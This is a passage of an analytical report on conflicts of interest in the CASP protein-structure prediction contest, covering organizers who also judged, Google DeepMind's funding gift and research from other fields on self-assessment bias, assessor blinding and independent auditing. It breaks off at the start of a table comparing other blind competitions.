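The models, scores and published targets from CASP16 are free to download. Because Yuan and colleagues published their formula, a reader could apply different weights to the Center's scores and see who would have won. The team's processed data and code are available only on request, so repeating the whole analysis is harder.

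The CASP call for targets allows providers to keep their experimental data confidential after the assessment. This probably helps CASP obtain targets from drug companies and from laboratories that have not yet published. But if a target stays confidential, outsiders have to trust the Center's scores and the assessors' reading of them.

Assessors interpret the results in their papers, which Moult and colleagues call probably the most important in the special issue on CASP7. These papers name winners, but they can also report a lack of progress. Yuan and colleagues found no obvious progress on single proteins between CASP15 and CASP16, even though the highest average GDT_HA of any group rose from 71.6 to 77.4. ColabFold's average also rose, from 64.7 to 72.2, although its method had barely changed, so the targets had probably become easier. When the team matched targets of similar difficulty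 from the two rounds, the best models averaged 80.80 in CASP15 and 81.01 in CASP16, a difference well within chance.

Assessors can also criticize the organizers. In one stage of CASP16, the organizers gave every group thousands of ready-made models from MassiveFold to see who could use them well. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the strongest teams had probably kept producing their own models during this stage, so the test did not separate skill at generating models from skill at choosing among them. They suggested asking groups to pick their top five from a fixed set. They also complained that few groups had submitted an extra model built from standard input data, which would have shown how much of a group's success came from its own data. That model did not count in the main rankings, and they recommended counting it in future. One of the paper's seven authors, Andriy Kryshtafovych, was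 himself an organizer.

The scientists who solve the target structures also publish analyses of the predictions, and the call for targets lists several such papers from earlier rounds. These scientists know their molecules best and may notice a biologically important error that the standard scores don't reflect, but they also have a stake in their own structures being right.

The ranking influences which predictors get to explain their work. At CASP7 the assessors chose speakers from the more successful teams, and the special issue included five papers by successful teams in the main categories. CASP6 had set aside a day for promising methods, but the organizers did not repeat it. One predictor had told them, "I don't come to CASP to listen to talks about things that don't work." A group that ranked low could find it hard to get a new idea heard. The organizers have tried to correct this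 by also inviting groups with interesting methods, and for CASP17 they asked all participants to nominate abstracts for a session on methods.

Predictors can announce their results before the assessors' papers appear. In their report on the Nankai and Tianjin team, 毛 and 杨 list first places for single proteins by a combined score and by overall accuracy, for immune complexes in the first stage and in both stages together, and for protein–nucleic acid complexes among servers only. There are so many rankings that several groups can each truthfully claim to have come first at something. In CASP16 the assessors said which ranking was the main one, but Yuan and colleagues' paper did not appear until August of the following year.

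## Where has CASP's separation of roles been incomplete?

CASP bars assessors from competing in the category they judge, but its published rules put few limits on organizers, target providers, advisers and funders, some of whom have held a second role in the same round. Nobody appears to have shown that such an overlap changed a ranking, although in several cases CASP has published too little for an outsider to check.

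### Organizers who also judged

Tim Hubbard helped organize CASP4, in 2000, and co-wrote the organizers' introduction to that round. He also co-wrote the official assessment of new folds, the hardest targets, for which Arthur Lesk was the named assessor. An organizer who also judges can influence the result by choosing both the targets and how to score them. Lesk's involvement was a safeguard because he did not run the round. Hubbard's double role does not seem to have been controversial, and Moult and colleagues show that he was still an organizer at CASP7.

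The overlap was larger in accuracy estimation, where groups predict how far a model is from the true structure. Organizers assessed this category in six consecutive rounds, from CASP7 (2006) to CASP12 (2016). kfidelis credits the CASP11 and CASP12 assessments to Andriy Kryshtafovych, who was on the organizing committee with Hubbard at CASP7. Kryshtafovych also works at the University of California, Davis, where the Prediction Center keeps the record of who sent each model. Blinding the assessor to predictors' identities in this category therefore depended on an organizer not looking at information that his university held.

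The forum post does not explain why an organizer did the job. One likely reason is that accuracy estimation takes less judgment to assess than most categories. An assessor can calculate how far each estimate was from the actual error, without deciding by eye which of two poor models has the better shape. Assessors still have to make some choices, such as whether to add up a group's Z-scores or average them. Adding them up favors groups that predicted more targets.

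Kryshtafovych's measures included LDDT and SphereGrinder, which came from the groups of two fellow organizers, Torsten Schwede and Krzysztof Fidelis. The 2018 post, evidently by Fidelis, also recommended three recent measures, including these two, to future assessors as "of particular interest". In CASP16 the two made up three-sixteenths of the weight in the ranking of single proteins. That ranking hardly changed when the assessors removed any one measure, so the organizers' tools probably did not decide who won.

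Accuracy estimation is one of CASP17's six categories, but CASP lists no assessor for it, although outside assessors had taken over judging the estimates by CASP14. In CASP17, groups estimate the accuracy of other people's models of protein complexes and of their own models of nucleic acids and ligands. The assessors for those molecules may also be judging the estimates. If the Prediction Center is judging them instead, CASP has returned to something like its 2016 arrangement.

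Organizers also co-write the papers of outside assessors. Kryshtafovych co-authored the official analyses of the hardest proteins in CASP11 and CASP12 and of single proteins in CASP16. There is a good reason to include him, since the Prediction Center supplies the scores. But assessors may hold back criticism of the organizers when an organizer is reading the draft. Co-authorship did not prevent Yuan and colleagues from criticizing the organizers' design of one stage of CASP16.

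Sometimes an assessor has acted as an organizer. Rhiju Das was one of the two named RNA assessors in CASP16, which included a test of predicting the water and ions around an RNA molecule. On 30 November 2024, just before the conference, the Protein Structure Prediction Center posted a message inviting participants in that test to join a session online. Das, his Stanford colleague Rachael Kretsch and Kryshtafovych signed it "on behalf of the CASP16 organizers". The invitation was harmless, but it suggests that people who judge a test in a new category may also help to run it. An assessor who designs a test is less likely to notice or report flaws in its design.

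### Whether organizers may compete

The rule that keeps assessors from competing does not mention organizers. Neither the CASP17 registration rules nor CASP's FAQ specifies whether an organizer's laboratory may enter. The organizers may have a private understanding that they stay out, and if so, they could easily publish it.

An organizer's laboratory would have a bigger advantage than an assessor's, because organizers see the proposed targets before anyone else in the contest, sometimes with the structure already solved. Even without passing on an answer, an organizer could learn from the proposals which kinds of molecule the laboratory should prepare for.

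The review of multiple entries also creates a conflict of interest, because organizers carry it out with the assessors. An organizer whose laboratory had two entries would help decide whether to accept both, unless the committee excluded that person. CASP does not mention a procedure for doing so.

It is unclear whether any of the five CASP17 organizers' laboratories took part, because CASP's count of registered groups does not name the groups. CASP could remove this uncertainty by barring organizers from taking part, as it does assessors, perhaps with an exception for baseline entries, which show what a standard program can do.

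### Shared institutions and advisers

Janani Durairaj, who judges ligand predictions in CASP17, collaborates with the organizer Torsten Schwede, and both work at the University of Basel. In September 2025 they and three others, including CASP's chair, John Moult, organized a one-day workshop in Basel on how the field should measure progress. One topic was what counts as a reliable true structure, which an assessor may have to decide when an experimental structure is doubtful.

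Durairaj works at the same university as an organizer, and an assessor may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague about which measures to use or which targets to drop. The shared affiliation does not give Durairaj a stake in any competitor. CASP values outside assessors partly because they bring in new ideas, and a collaborator of an organizer is less of an outsider. But Durairaj also worked on the CASP15 ligand assessment and is plainly qualified, and few people know how to score these predictions. Identity blinding does not protect against an organizer's influence on an assessor, but publishing the scores gives some protection because others can rank the groups by different measures.

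The scientific advisory board has closer ties to competitors. Its members include David Baker, whose laboratory at the University of Washington developed the prediction program RoseTTAFold, Minkyung Baek, who led that work while she was there, and John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold2 at Google DeepMind. CASP directs people who only want a structure to the AlphaFold database, the AlphaFold2-based ColabFold and the RoseTTAFold server, and says the servers have proved reliable in CASP.

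Advisers like these could steer the contest toward problems that their own methods handle well, or learn early which categories the organizers are planning. CASP does not publish the board's advice, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence it has. The plans for CASP17 do not favor the advisers' programs. The organizers concentrated on immune complexes, which they call a major area of failure for current deep-learning methods, and looked for targets that AlphaFold3 could not model well.

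### Structure providers as judges

In CASP16, scientists who had supplied RNA and DNA structures also evaluated predictions of those structures, as providers had done in CASP15. Kretsch, Albrecht and colleagues invited all 22 provider groups to contribute to *Functional relevance of CASP16 nucleic acid predictions as evaluated by structure providers* (2025), and 12 did, covering 18 of about 40 targets. The providers wrote the paper with Das, an official assessor, and the organizers Moult and Kryshtafovych.

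Judging is awkward for a provider because their own structure is the standard of comparison, and a prediction that disagrees with it might be right. Providers may also give too much weight to the features that made their structure interesting to them. Ten groups did not contribute, and they may have viewed the predictions differently.

The providers' knowledge was still valuable, for example in judging models of an RNA from a plant virus. Part of this RNA forms a ring around one end of the chain, which stops the cell's enzymes from breaking the RNA down. The Vfold group's model was the best by most of CASP's measures, but Jeanine Gezelle and Anna-Lena Steckelberg, who had provided the structure, found that it contained a real knot. The knot could have formed only if one end of the RNA had passed through a closed ring, which they considered highly improbable. Most of the high-scoring models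 had similar knots.

Another group, RNApolis, had placed a small hairpin loop on the correct side of the ring. Its best model also had the smallest average deviation from the experimental structure, 7.46 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), but it lacked contacts that the providers considered important. A specialist in this kind of RNA noticed that the leading model was physically implausible, which the standard scores had not shown.

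The conflict of interest is clearer in a second case. Manju Ojha and Deepak Koirala supplied two versions of an RNA segment from HIV, one with a single mutation. Another laboratory had already published a crystal structure of the same segment, also a CASP16 target, with its parts arranged differently. Ojha and Koirala therefore judged predictions against their own answer to an open scientific question.

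The five best models of Ojha and Koirala's unmutated RNA reproduced its individual arms fairly well but put them together incorrectly, with overall deviations of 7.8 to 9.4 ångströms. Vfold's best model of the mutant deviated by only 3.08 ångströms. Ojha and Koirala acknowledged that contacts between neighboring molecules in the crystal might have held the unmutated RNA in one particular shape, so the models could be closer to its shape in solution than their scores indicated. A provider with more at stake might not have pointed out this weakness in their own evidence.

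The arrangement had several safeguards. Each section of the paper names the people who supplied the structure, so readers know whose work the predictions were judged against. The Prediction Center computed the scores separately, and the assessors published an analysis of all the nucleic acid targets. CASP had also posted its results in December 2024, four months before the providers' paper appeared, so the paper could not have altered the official ranking. Kretsch and colleagues concluded that the models were often least accurate in the regions that matter most for function, which is unfavorable to the competitors in general and does not favor any one of them.

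A less clear case in the same round involved Protein A, which has two parts joined by a flexible linker. Researchers at Duke University and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran the sessions on these predictions with Gaetano Montelione, the assessor for ensembles. They later presented an evaluation comparing the predictions with experimental data. If their laboratories also produced those data, they were in the same position as the RNA providers.

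A week before the conference session, the team asked predictors for their names, group numbers and a summary of their methods so that it could choose speakers. The ranking was probably final that close to the conference, in which case the request did not weaken the identity blinding. CASP could avoid this doubt by sending such requests through the Prediction Center.

### The funding crisis and DeepMind's gift

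In September 2024, during CASP16, the organizers told participants that they did not expect to offer outstanding predictors fellowships to attend the conference, because of the "extremely tight funding situation". CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth about $639,000 a year, or almost $1.3 million per two-year round, then ended in 2025.

On 19 July 2025 CASP announced that Google DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift" to support it until it found longer-term funding. DeepMind had won the contest before, and one of its scientists, Jumper, sat on CASP's advisory board. The company was paying for a test that it had used to prove the quality of its product and might want to enter again.

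A donor in this position could ask for targets or categories that suit its methods. The organizers might also soften criticism without being asked, in the hope of another donation. Both risks are greater when the recipient has no other source of money.

CASP's announcement is somewhat reassuring. It publicly disclosed the gift and described it as unrestricted, meaning that it came without conditions on how CASP spends it. A single payment also gives the donor less power than a yearly one that it could threaten to stop. However, CASP did not give the amount in its announcement or publish any agreement, so its description of the gift as "unrestricted" is the only public evidence about the terms.

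The gift cannot have affected the CASP16 rankings, because the assessors had presented them seven months earlier. There is also little sign that it made the organizers kinder to DeepMind afterwards. In their plans for CASP17, the organizers wrote that the CASP16 results "suggest a performance plateau" and that deep-learning methods were usually no better than older approaches for nucleic acids.

The decision to look for targets that AlphaFold3 handles badly also works against DeepMind's best-known program. It could help DeepMind only if the company entered a newer program that does well on such targets. The public counts give only totals, so it is unclear whether DeepMind entered CASP17.

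It is also uncertain who paid for most of CASP17. The gift was for about twelve months. If it started in July 2025, it would have run out around the middle of 2026, before the prediction season ended and the assessors started their main work. CASP's web pages still credit NIH as the sponsor. NIH may have resumed its support, or the credit may be left over from the old grant.

CASP could reduce the remaining risk by publishing the amount and dates of the donation and any agreement with the donor. It would also help if an employee of a company that funds CASP left the advisory board while the funding lasts, or at least stayed out of discussions about targets and categories. None of the CASP17 assessors works for DeepMind, so the company has no direct part in the judging.

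### Announcing one's own victory

Predictors can also report the results, as the Nankai and Tianjin team did through 毛 and 杨. Tianjin Daily published the same claim on 1 December 2026, citing the city's science and technology bureau. The bureau is a local government office with no role in CASP, so its statement does not confirm the result.

Zheng Wei of Nankai and Meng Xiangfei, the supercomputing center's chief scientist, led the team. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among the candidate structures. The table matches the claims that 毛 and 杨 list with the CASP17 assessors whose categories seem to cover them.

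| What the team said it came first in | Which ranking | CASP17 assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Combined score; overall accuracy | Ronan Keegan, for difficult proteins |
| Number of copies of each chain in a complex | Accuracy | None named for this task |
| Immune complexes | First stage; both stages together | Dawid Zyla |
| Protein complexes overall | First stage; both stages together | Ronan Keegan |
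| Protein–nucleic acid complexes | Both stages together, servers only | Probably the RNA team |
| Accuracy estimates for protein complexes and single nucleic acid molecules | Three sets of models | None named for this category |

Neither 毛 and 杨 nor Tianjin Daily quotes an assessor or gives a score or a margin over the second-placed group. The claims may well be correct. CASP had scheduled the release of its results for the previous day, so the team could have read its positions directly from CASP's tables. But the assessors' verdict involves more than table positions, because assessors also test whether chance could explain the gaps between the leading groups and explain which ranking they consider the main one.

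CASP results can be ranked in many ways, which gives many opportunities for selective reporting. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the ranking page for protein structures in CASP16, lets the reader score groups by GDT_TS or by the assessors' formula, use each group's first model or its best one, and include all groups or only servers. It also totals the Z-scores in at least three ways. Together, these options produce at least 24 rankings, before the reader separates easy targets from hard ones.

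The Tianjin team's claims cover several categories and include the combined score for single proteins, so the team is unlikely to have chosen a single table where it happened to do well. The claim about protein–nucleic acid complexes is the most limited because it covers only servers, and an expert group may have done better.

CASP's main safeguard is that it publishes the scores, so anyone can check a group's announcement against them. Its 2018 rule on revealing the scores of anonymous groups served the same purpose. CASP17's registration rules do not restrict how groups advertise their results or ask them to state which ranking they mean. Asking groups to name the ranking would be a small change, and it would let readers find the right table without waiting a year for the assessors' paper.

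## What evidence is there that separating the roles changes results?

Testing the effect of role separation directly would require running the same contest twice, once with outside assessors and once with organizers or predictors as judges, and comparing the rankings. CASP provides no such comparison, because outside teams have judged its main categories since the first round in 1994. The closest case is accuracy estimation, which organizers judged for six rounds and outsiders judged later. But the targets and prediction methods changed over the same years, so a shift in the results could not be attributed to the new judges alone.

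The evidence for separation therefore comes mainly from studies in other fields. Some compare developers' tests of their own methods with tests by outsiders. Others concern what a judge knows, who hires and pays the judge, and how much independent judges agree.

### Developers who test their own methods

Referees and journals in computational biology often require researchers who propose a new method to compare it with existing ones. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, argue that this forces researchers to act as "judge, jury and executioner" in their own case. They surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found that the authors' method came out best in what they call an unreasonable majority of cases. None of the papers presented its authors' method as good but not the best.

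If several papers each rank their own method first on the same test, at most one of them can be right. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a series of talks about programs that match short fragments of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table put the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. If ten speakers did this, Bowtie's average rank would be 2, while each speaker's program would rank first in one table and third at best in the other nine, for an average of 2.8 or worse.

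Norel and colleagues blame much of the problem on selective reporting. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures, and most methods tested on more than two did not come first on all of them. CASP assessors face a similar problem when they decide how to weight measures, because a group that leads on one measure can fall behind when another gets equal weight.

A survey of this kind cannot distinguish biased testing from selective publication. A researcher whose new method loses to older ones may abandon it or fail to get it published, so most published methods would be winners even if every author tested honestly. Gustavo Stolovitzky, one of the survey's three authors, helped develop DREAM, a set of contests modeled on CASP, and so had a stake in the argument for outside assessment.

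Measuring the bias requires comparing developers' results with those of people who have no stake in the outcome. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, for programs that clean up the raw data from one type of laboratory chip. The chip measures methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers had proposed dozens of these programs and compared them many times.

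Suppose a team introduces method B and compares it with an existing method A. Buchka and colleagues call this comparison non-neutral, because the team wants B to win. Later another team introduces method C and compares it with both A and B. This team wants C to win but has no stake in the order of A and B, so its comparison of those two counts as neutral. Comparisons in papers that introduce no new method also count as neutral. From 27 papers, Buchka and colleagues extracted every pair of methods with at least one comparison of each kind, and recorded how often the newer method ranked higher.

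| What they counted | Newer method ranked higher by its own authors | Newer method ranked higher by neutral authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs of methods) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) | 30.4 points |
| Separate tests within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) | 22.0 points |

Neutral authors ranked the newer method above the older one in more than 60% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. If newer methods were no better, the figure would be about half, so the field was making progress, though less than the introducing papers suggested. The difference between neutral and introducing authors is smaller when tests are counted separately, because introducing authors reported some individual tests that their own method lost, even when their paper ranked it first overall. The general improvement of methods over time cannot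 explain the difference, since both groups compared the same pairs.

Buchka and colleagues present the study as an illustration and list many weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were non-neutral, expected them to be optimistic, and sometimes had to read values off blurred graphs. He recorded which method did better but not by how much. Some programs changed between comparisons, and nobody could confirm that the "neutral" authors had no ties to a method's developers. Many comparisons overlapped, which ruled out ordinary confidence intervals. The 94.7% comes from only 19 comparisons, so one more loss would have lowered it by about five points.

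Selective publication could also explain part of the difference. A method that happens to do well on its first test data is more likely to be published, and it will probably do worse on later data. CASP addresses this by testing every method on new targets and publishing weak scores as well as strong ones. These measures are separate from the choice of judge.

Authors may also favor their own method without meaning to deceive. They know its settings better than those of rival programs, and they look for a bug when it gives a strange result but may accept a strange result from a competitor. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) adds that authors may consciously or subconsciously fit the method and the test to each other, for example by choosing which data sets to report.

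This familiarity problem also limits neutral comparisons. An outsider who runs ten programs may run some of them badly, and then a good method loses because the tester lacked skill. CASP avoids this by having each group run its own method as well as it can while someone else judges the output. The evidence from Buchka and colleagues is more relevant to the use of an outside judge than to having groups run their own methods.

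Readers may not be able to tell from a test's design whether developers were assessing their own method. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods*, a 2025 survey of software for analyzing individual cells, covers 130 papers that only compared methods and 152 that introduced one. The two groups had broadly similar designs, with a correlation of 0.83 across the features surveyed. The median number of experimental data sets was six in the comparison papers and five in the method papers. The survey did not record which methods performed best, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result, but it suggests that asking developers to use more data sets would not by itself make their tests neutral.

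### Judges who know whose work they are judging

The best evidence on identity blinding comes from clinical trials. In many trials, a doctor or researcher who may hope that the new treatment works has to judge whether each patient has improved. A blinded assessor makes this judgment without knowing which treatment the patient received.

Researchers have measured the effect of blinding assessors in two ways. One is to compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not, but those trials may differ in other respects, such as how carefully the investigators ran them. The other, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues used in 2012, is to study trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. Because the patients, treatment and trial are the same, a systematic difference between the two sets of judgments most likely comes from what the assessors knew.

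*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review, reports a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 for outcomes that require a subjective yes-or-no judgment. The figure comes from a single study, apparently by Hróbjartsson and colleagues. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in treated and untreated patients, and a value below 1 means that the treatment helped. Researchers divide the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' odds ratio, so 0.64 means that the treatment looked better to the assessors who knew which patients had received it.

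In a hypothetical trial, half of the untreated patients do badly. Blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.80 for the treatment and count about 44 of every 100 treated patients as doing badly. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would find an odds ratio of 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51, and would count only 34. The 95% confidence interval for the bias factor of 0.64 runs from 0.43 to 0.96, which corresponds to between 26 and 43 patients in this example, so the bias could be very large or almost negligible.

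Single studies of other kinds of subjective outcome also found that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits. When they rated patients on a scale, the exaggeration was 0.23 standard deviations. When they recorded the time until an event, the equivalent ratio was 0.73. According to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, earlier reviews found exaggeration of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

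The effect disappears in some other analyses. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes and found a ratio of 1.01, or almost no difference. One likely reason is that an assessor's hopes can influence a judgment about pain or healing but can hardly influence whether a patient has died. Another is that the unblinded group included trials whose reports left the blinding unclear, and some of those may have had blinded assessors.

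*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, included 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The reviewers concluded, with low certainty, that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate the benefit of treatments. Restricting the analysis to subjective outcomes gave similar results. They were more confident about comparisons within trials, which are a better design but provided much less data. Three such studies together suggested that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate the benefit.

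These results support identity blinding in CASP most strongly where assessors rank models by eye, as they did for the hardest targets at CASP7. They are less relevant to the choice of a scoring formula, because a clinical assessor who fills in a rating scale makes no comparable choice.

The direction of the bias also differs between trials and CASP. In a trial, the assessor usually hopes that the new treatment beats the old one, so bias tends to push trials the same way. A CASP assessor judges more than a hundred groups and might favor a friend, a famous laboratory or a particular approach. Different assessors would have different favorites, so any bias might average out over several rounds but still decide the winner of one.

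Medical researchers have been slow to act on this evidence. Investigators often cannot blind patients and doctors, for instance when the treatment is an operation, but they can usually still recruit an assessor who does not know which treatment each patient received. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that investigators seldom did this in trials where patients and doctors knew the treatment. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review published in 2026, still describes unblinded assessors as a source of bias that often favors the experimental treatment.

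### Judges whom the tested party hires

A judge can also have a reason to please the party under test. The Indian state of Gujarat has used private auditors to check industrial pollution since 1996. An auditor measures a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sends the state regulator an annual report. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment to test what would happen if plants did neither.

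The researchers worked with the regulator, which agreed that the existing audits were unreliable. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. The other 240 stayed in the old one.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Nobody; the researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
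| Fee | Agreed with the plant; often less than the cost of taking the readings | Flat, set in advance, and high enough to cover the readings |
| Checks on the auditor | Not part of the system | Independent agencies measured again after a random 20% of audits |
| Bonus for accurate reports | None | In the second year |

To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers sent independent agencies to take the same readings at the same plants, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* from J-PAL, a research center that runs field experiments on poverty and public policy. The agencies visited a random subset of plants soon after the auditors did, and all the plants one year after the new system began. Auditors and agencies followed the same procedures, so a large gap between their readings pointed more to false reporting than to a difference in method.

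Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less. A truthful audit does not itself reduce pollution, so the plants probably cut their emissions because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees and possible second measurements together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have been enough, because auditors would no longer need to please a plant to be rehired the next year. Second measurements alone might also have been enough, even with plants choosing their auditors, if auditors feared getting caught.

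An auditor who is paid less than the cost of measuring may invent the readings whoever is paying. Part of the improvement may therefore also have come from paying auditors enough to do the job, rather than from making them independent. The bonus came a year after the other changes, so the researchers could compare the two years, but by then auditors had also had a year to get used to the new rules.

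To separate the effects of choice, payment and checks, the researchers would have needed eight groups of about 59 plants, one for each combination of the three being changed or left alone. Adding the fee would have made sixteen groups of about 30, probably too few to detect anything but a large effect.

The Gujarat result applies to judges whom the tested party selects and pays. CASP's predictors neither select nor pay their assessors, so the assessors are in a better position than auditors were under Gujarat's old system. But CASP's organizers choose assessors by judgment, so an organizer with a preference could act on it. Gujarat's new system prevented this by assigning auditors at random.

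CASP also has only a partial counterpart to the second measurements in Gujarat, where auditors knew that one in five audits would be checked. CASP publishes models and scores, so anyone can recompute a ranking, but no one is assigned to do so for a random share of the results, and assessors know only that a check is possible.

The payment arrangements are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 gift went to the organizers, not the assessors, whereas plants in Gujarat paid their auditors directly and could replace them. The experiment found that false reporting was widespread under that arrangement, combined with low fees and a lack of checks. It does not show whether a competitor's donation to an organizer changes how an independent assessor ranks the competitors.

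The audits also measured a quantity with a true value, and the main failure was dishonesty. CASP assessors have few opportunities to misreport scores, because the Prediction Center computes them. They do decide which scores to use and what those scores mean, and a second measurement cannot show whether those judgments are right.

### Independent judges who still disagree

An honest and independent judge still has to decide how to analyze the results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much those decisions matter. They gave many teams the same data and asked them all whether soccer referees give more red cards (ejections) to players with darker skin.

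The data covered 146,028 pairings of 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain with 3,147 referees. Photos were available for 1,586 of the players. Two people who did not know the research question rated skin tone from these photos, and their ratings agreed closely.

Each team chose its own analysis and submitted a description of it. The organizers passed the descriptions, without the results, to the other teams for comment. The teams could then revise their approach, submit a final analysis and discuss everyone's findings. Twenty-nine teams with 61 analysts finished. If the comments had any effect, they should have brought the analyses closer together.

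The final estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. They are again odds ratios, but here a value above 1 means more red cards for darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found one in the opposite direction. Every team took the number of games into account, but beyond that they used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as the player's position, height or age.

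The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the second ran from 0.11 to almost 79. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates fell between 1.02 and 1.48. Most teams therefore agreed on a small or moderate effect and disagreed mainly over whether chance could explain it.

Silberzahn and colleagues found little to explain the spread in the teams' estimates. Team leaders' initial beliefs had no significant relationship with their results. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise found a significant effect slightly more often than the others (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied about as much. Teams whose plans other analysts rated highly had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for teams with lower ratings. When experts scored each analysis for specific statistical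 problems, the scores did not predict the size of the estimate.

The teams disagreed about which choices were reasonable. Ten had controlled for a player's club or league, although the data recorded these only at the time of collection and many players had changed clubs. The organizers asked those teams to repeat their analysis without the two variables, then let them decide which version to keep. Daniel Molden, a co-author, strongly disagreed with letting them choose. He considered using these variables a major mistake, not a matter of judgment.

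If one of the 29 teams had done the study alone, there would have been a 69% chance of a significant result. An analyst who wanted that result could try three of the 29 analyses at random and have about a 98% chance that at least one was significant. An analyst who wanted a non-significant result could use three attempts to raise the chance of getting one from 31% to 69%. A judge with no stake has no reason to keep trying until a particular result appears, but still has to pick one analysis, and an equally honest judge might pick another.

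Christina Sauer, in a thesis at the University of Munich, applied the same idea to tests of computational methods. She extended an existing comparison and showed that its results varied with design and analysis decisions, and that someone could easily use this variation to obtain a favorable result. These decisions included how to treat missing results and how to turn scores into a ranking, both of which CASP assessors also have to decide.

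Some differences between analysts' results may also arise because the analysts answered different questions. A team that controls for position asks whether referees treat players in the same position differently, while a team that leaves position out asks about players in general. The CASP16 assessors faced a similar choice between ranking groups by their best model and ranking them by their first, and neither ranking was wrong.

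Silberzahn and colleagues warn against generalizing from one data set. They chose a narrow question, which may have reduced the disagreement. In a follow-up on gender and status in intellectual debates, more than 40 analysts also had to decide how to measure concepts such as academic status. Their estimates varied far more, and some analysts found significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis. How much analysts disagree probably depends on how many choices the question leaves to them.

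By that standard, CASP's single-protein category is an easy case, because the Prediction Center has already computed the scores and the assessors can follow earlier rounds. A new category leaves more to the assessors' judgment, since they may also be deciding what counts as a good prediction.

For researchers working alone, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend running every defensible analysis and reporting all the results. The CASP16 assessors did this on a small scale when they removed each measure in turn. A contest could also appoint two teams to judge the same predictions without consulting each other, much as CASP and CAPRI do for shared targets. Either approach would show how much the results depend on the judge's choices, which a single independent ranking does not show.

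### Organizers who set the question

The evidence on organizers is much weaker. In DREAM, a contest Stolovitzky helped develop, teams try to work out facts that the organizers have withheld from recent, unpublished biological data. According to *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, the assessments are blind to the participants' methods and identities.

One team that did well in a DREAM challenge about which genes a particular protein controls thought it had succeeded partly because it interpreted the data with a model it knew the organizers favored. The team repeated this in *Success in the DREAM3 Signaling Response Challenge Using Simple Weighted-Average Imputation* and argued that contests should test predictions of real data, where the organizers' interpretation matters less.

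Blinding the assessment does not prevent this, because the organizers' views can shape the correct answer before anyone submits an entry. In CASP, an experiment determines the answer, which leaves less room for opinion, although organizers still choose the targets. The DREAM team wrote that the shared model explained its success "at least in small part", which identifies a possible source of bias but not its size.

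### Which roles the studies test

| Evidence | Role tested | Comparison | Nearest rule or practice in CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norel and colleagues; Buchka and colleagues | Judge | Developers of a method against outsiders | Assessors may not compete in the category they judge |
| Trials with blinded and unblinded assessors | Judge | Assessors who know the treatment against those who do not | Identity blinding |
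| Duflo and colleagues | Judge and funder | Auditors whom a plant hires against auditors whom it neither chooses nor pays | Organizers choose the assessors |
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Judge | Independent analysts against one another | Assessors choose measures and weights |
| The DREAM team's account | Organizer | None | Organizers choose targets and categories |

None of these studies tests whether rotating judges changes results. The auditors in Gujarat could no longer build a relationship with a client, but nobody compared a judge who stayed for several years with one who served once. The studies also don't cover the most common kind of tie in CASP. Developers in the study by Buchka and colleagues had a direct stake in one method, whereas a typical CASP assessor has a former competitor, a colleague or a possible future judge among the entrants.

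The experiment in Gujarat dealt with payments from a plant to its auditor, so the effect of a competitor funding the organizers remains untested. An organizer who also judges can choose both the problems and how to score them, but no study here compares the results with those of a separate judge.

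## How do other blind competitions divide the roles?

Several contests adopted CASP's blind test but not its division of roles. *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration* (2021), an article from CASP's US government sponsor, NIGMS, describes CAPRI and CAFA (a contest in predicting what proteins do) as similarly structured efforts inspired by CASP. But CAPRI has kept much the same judges for about twenty years. In other contests software scores the predictions, and in some the organizers compete.

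| Contest | Who sets the problems | Who may enter | Who judges | Do the judges change? | Who publishes the results |
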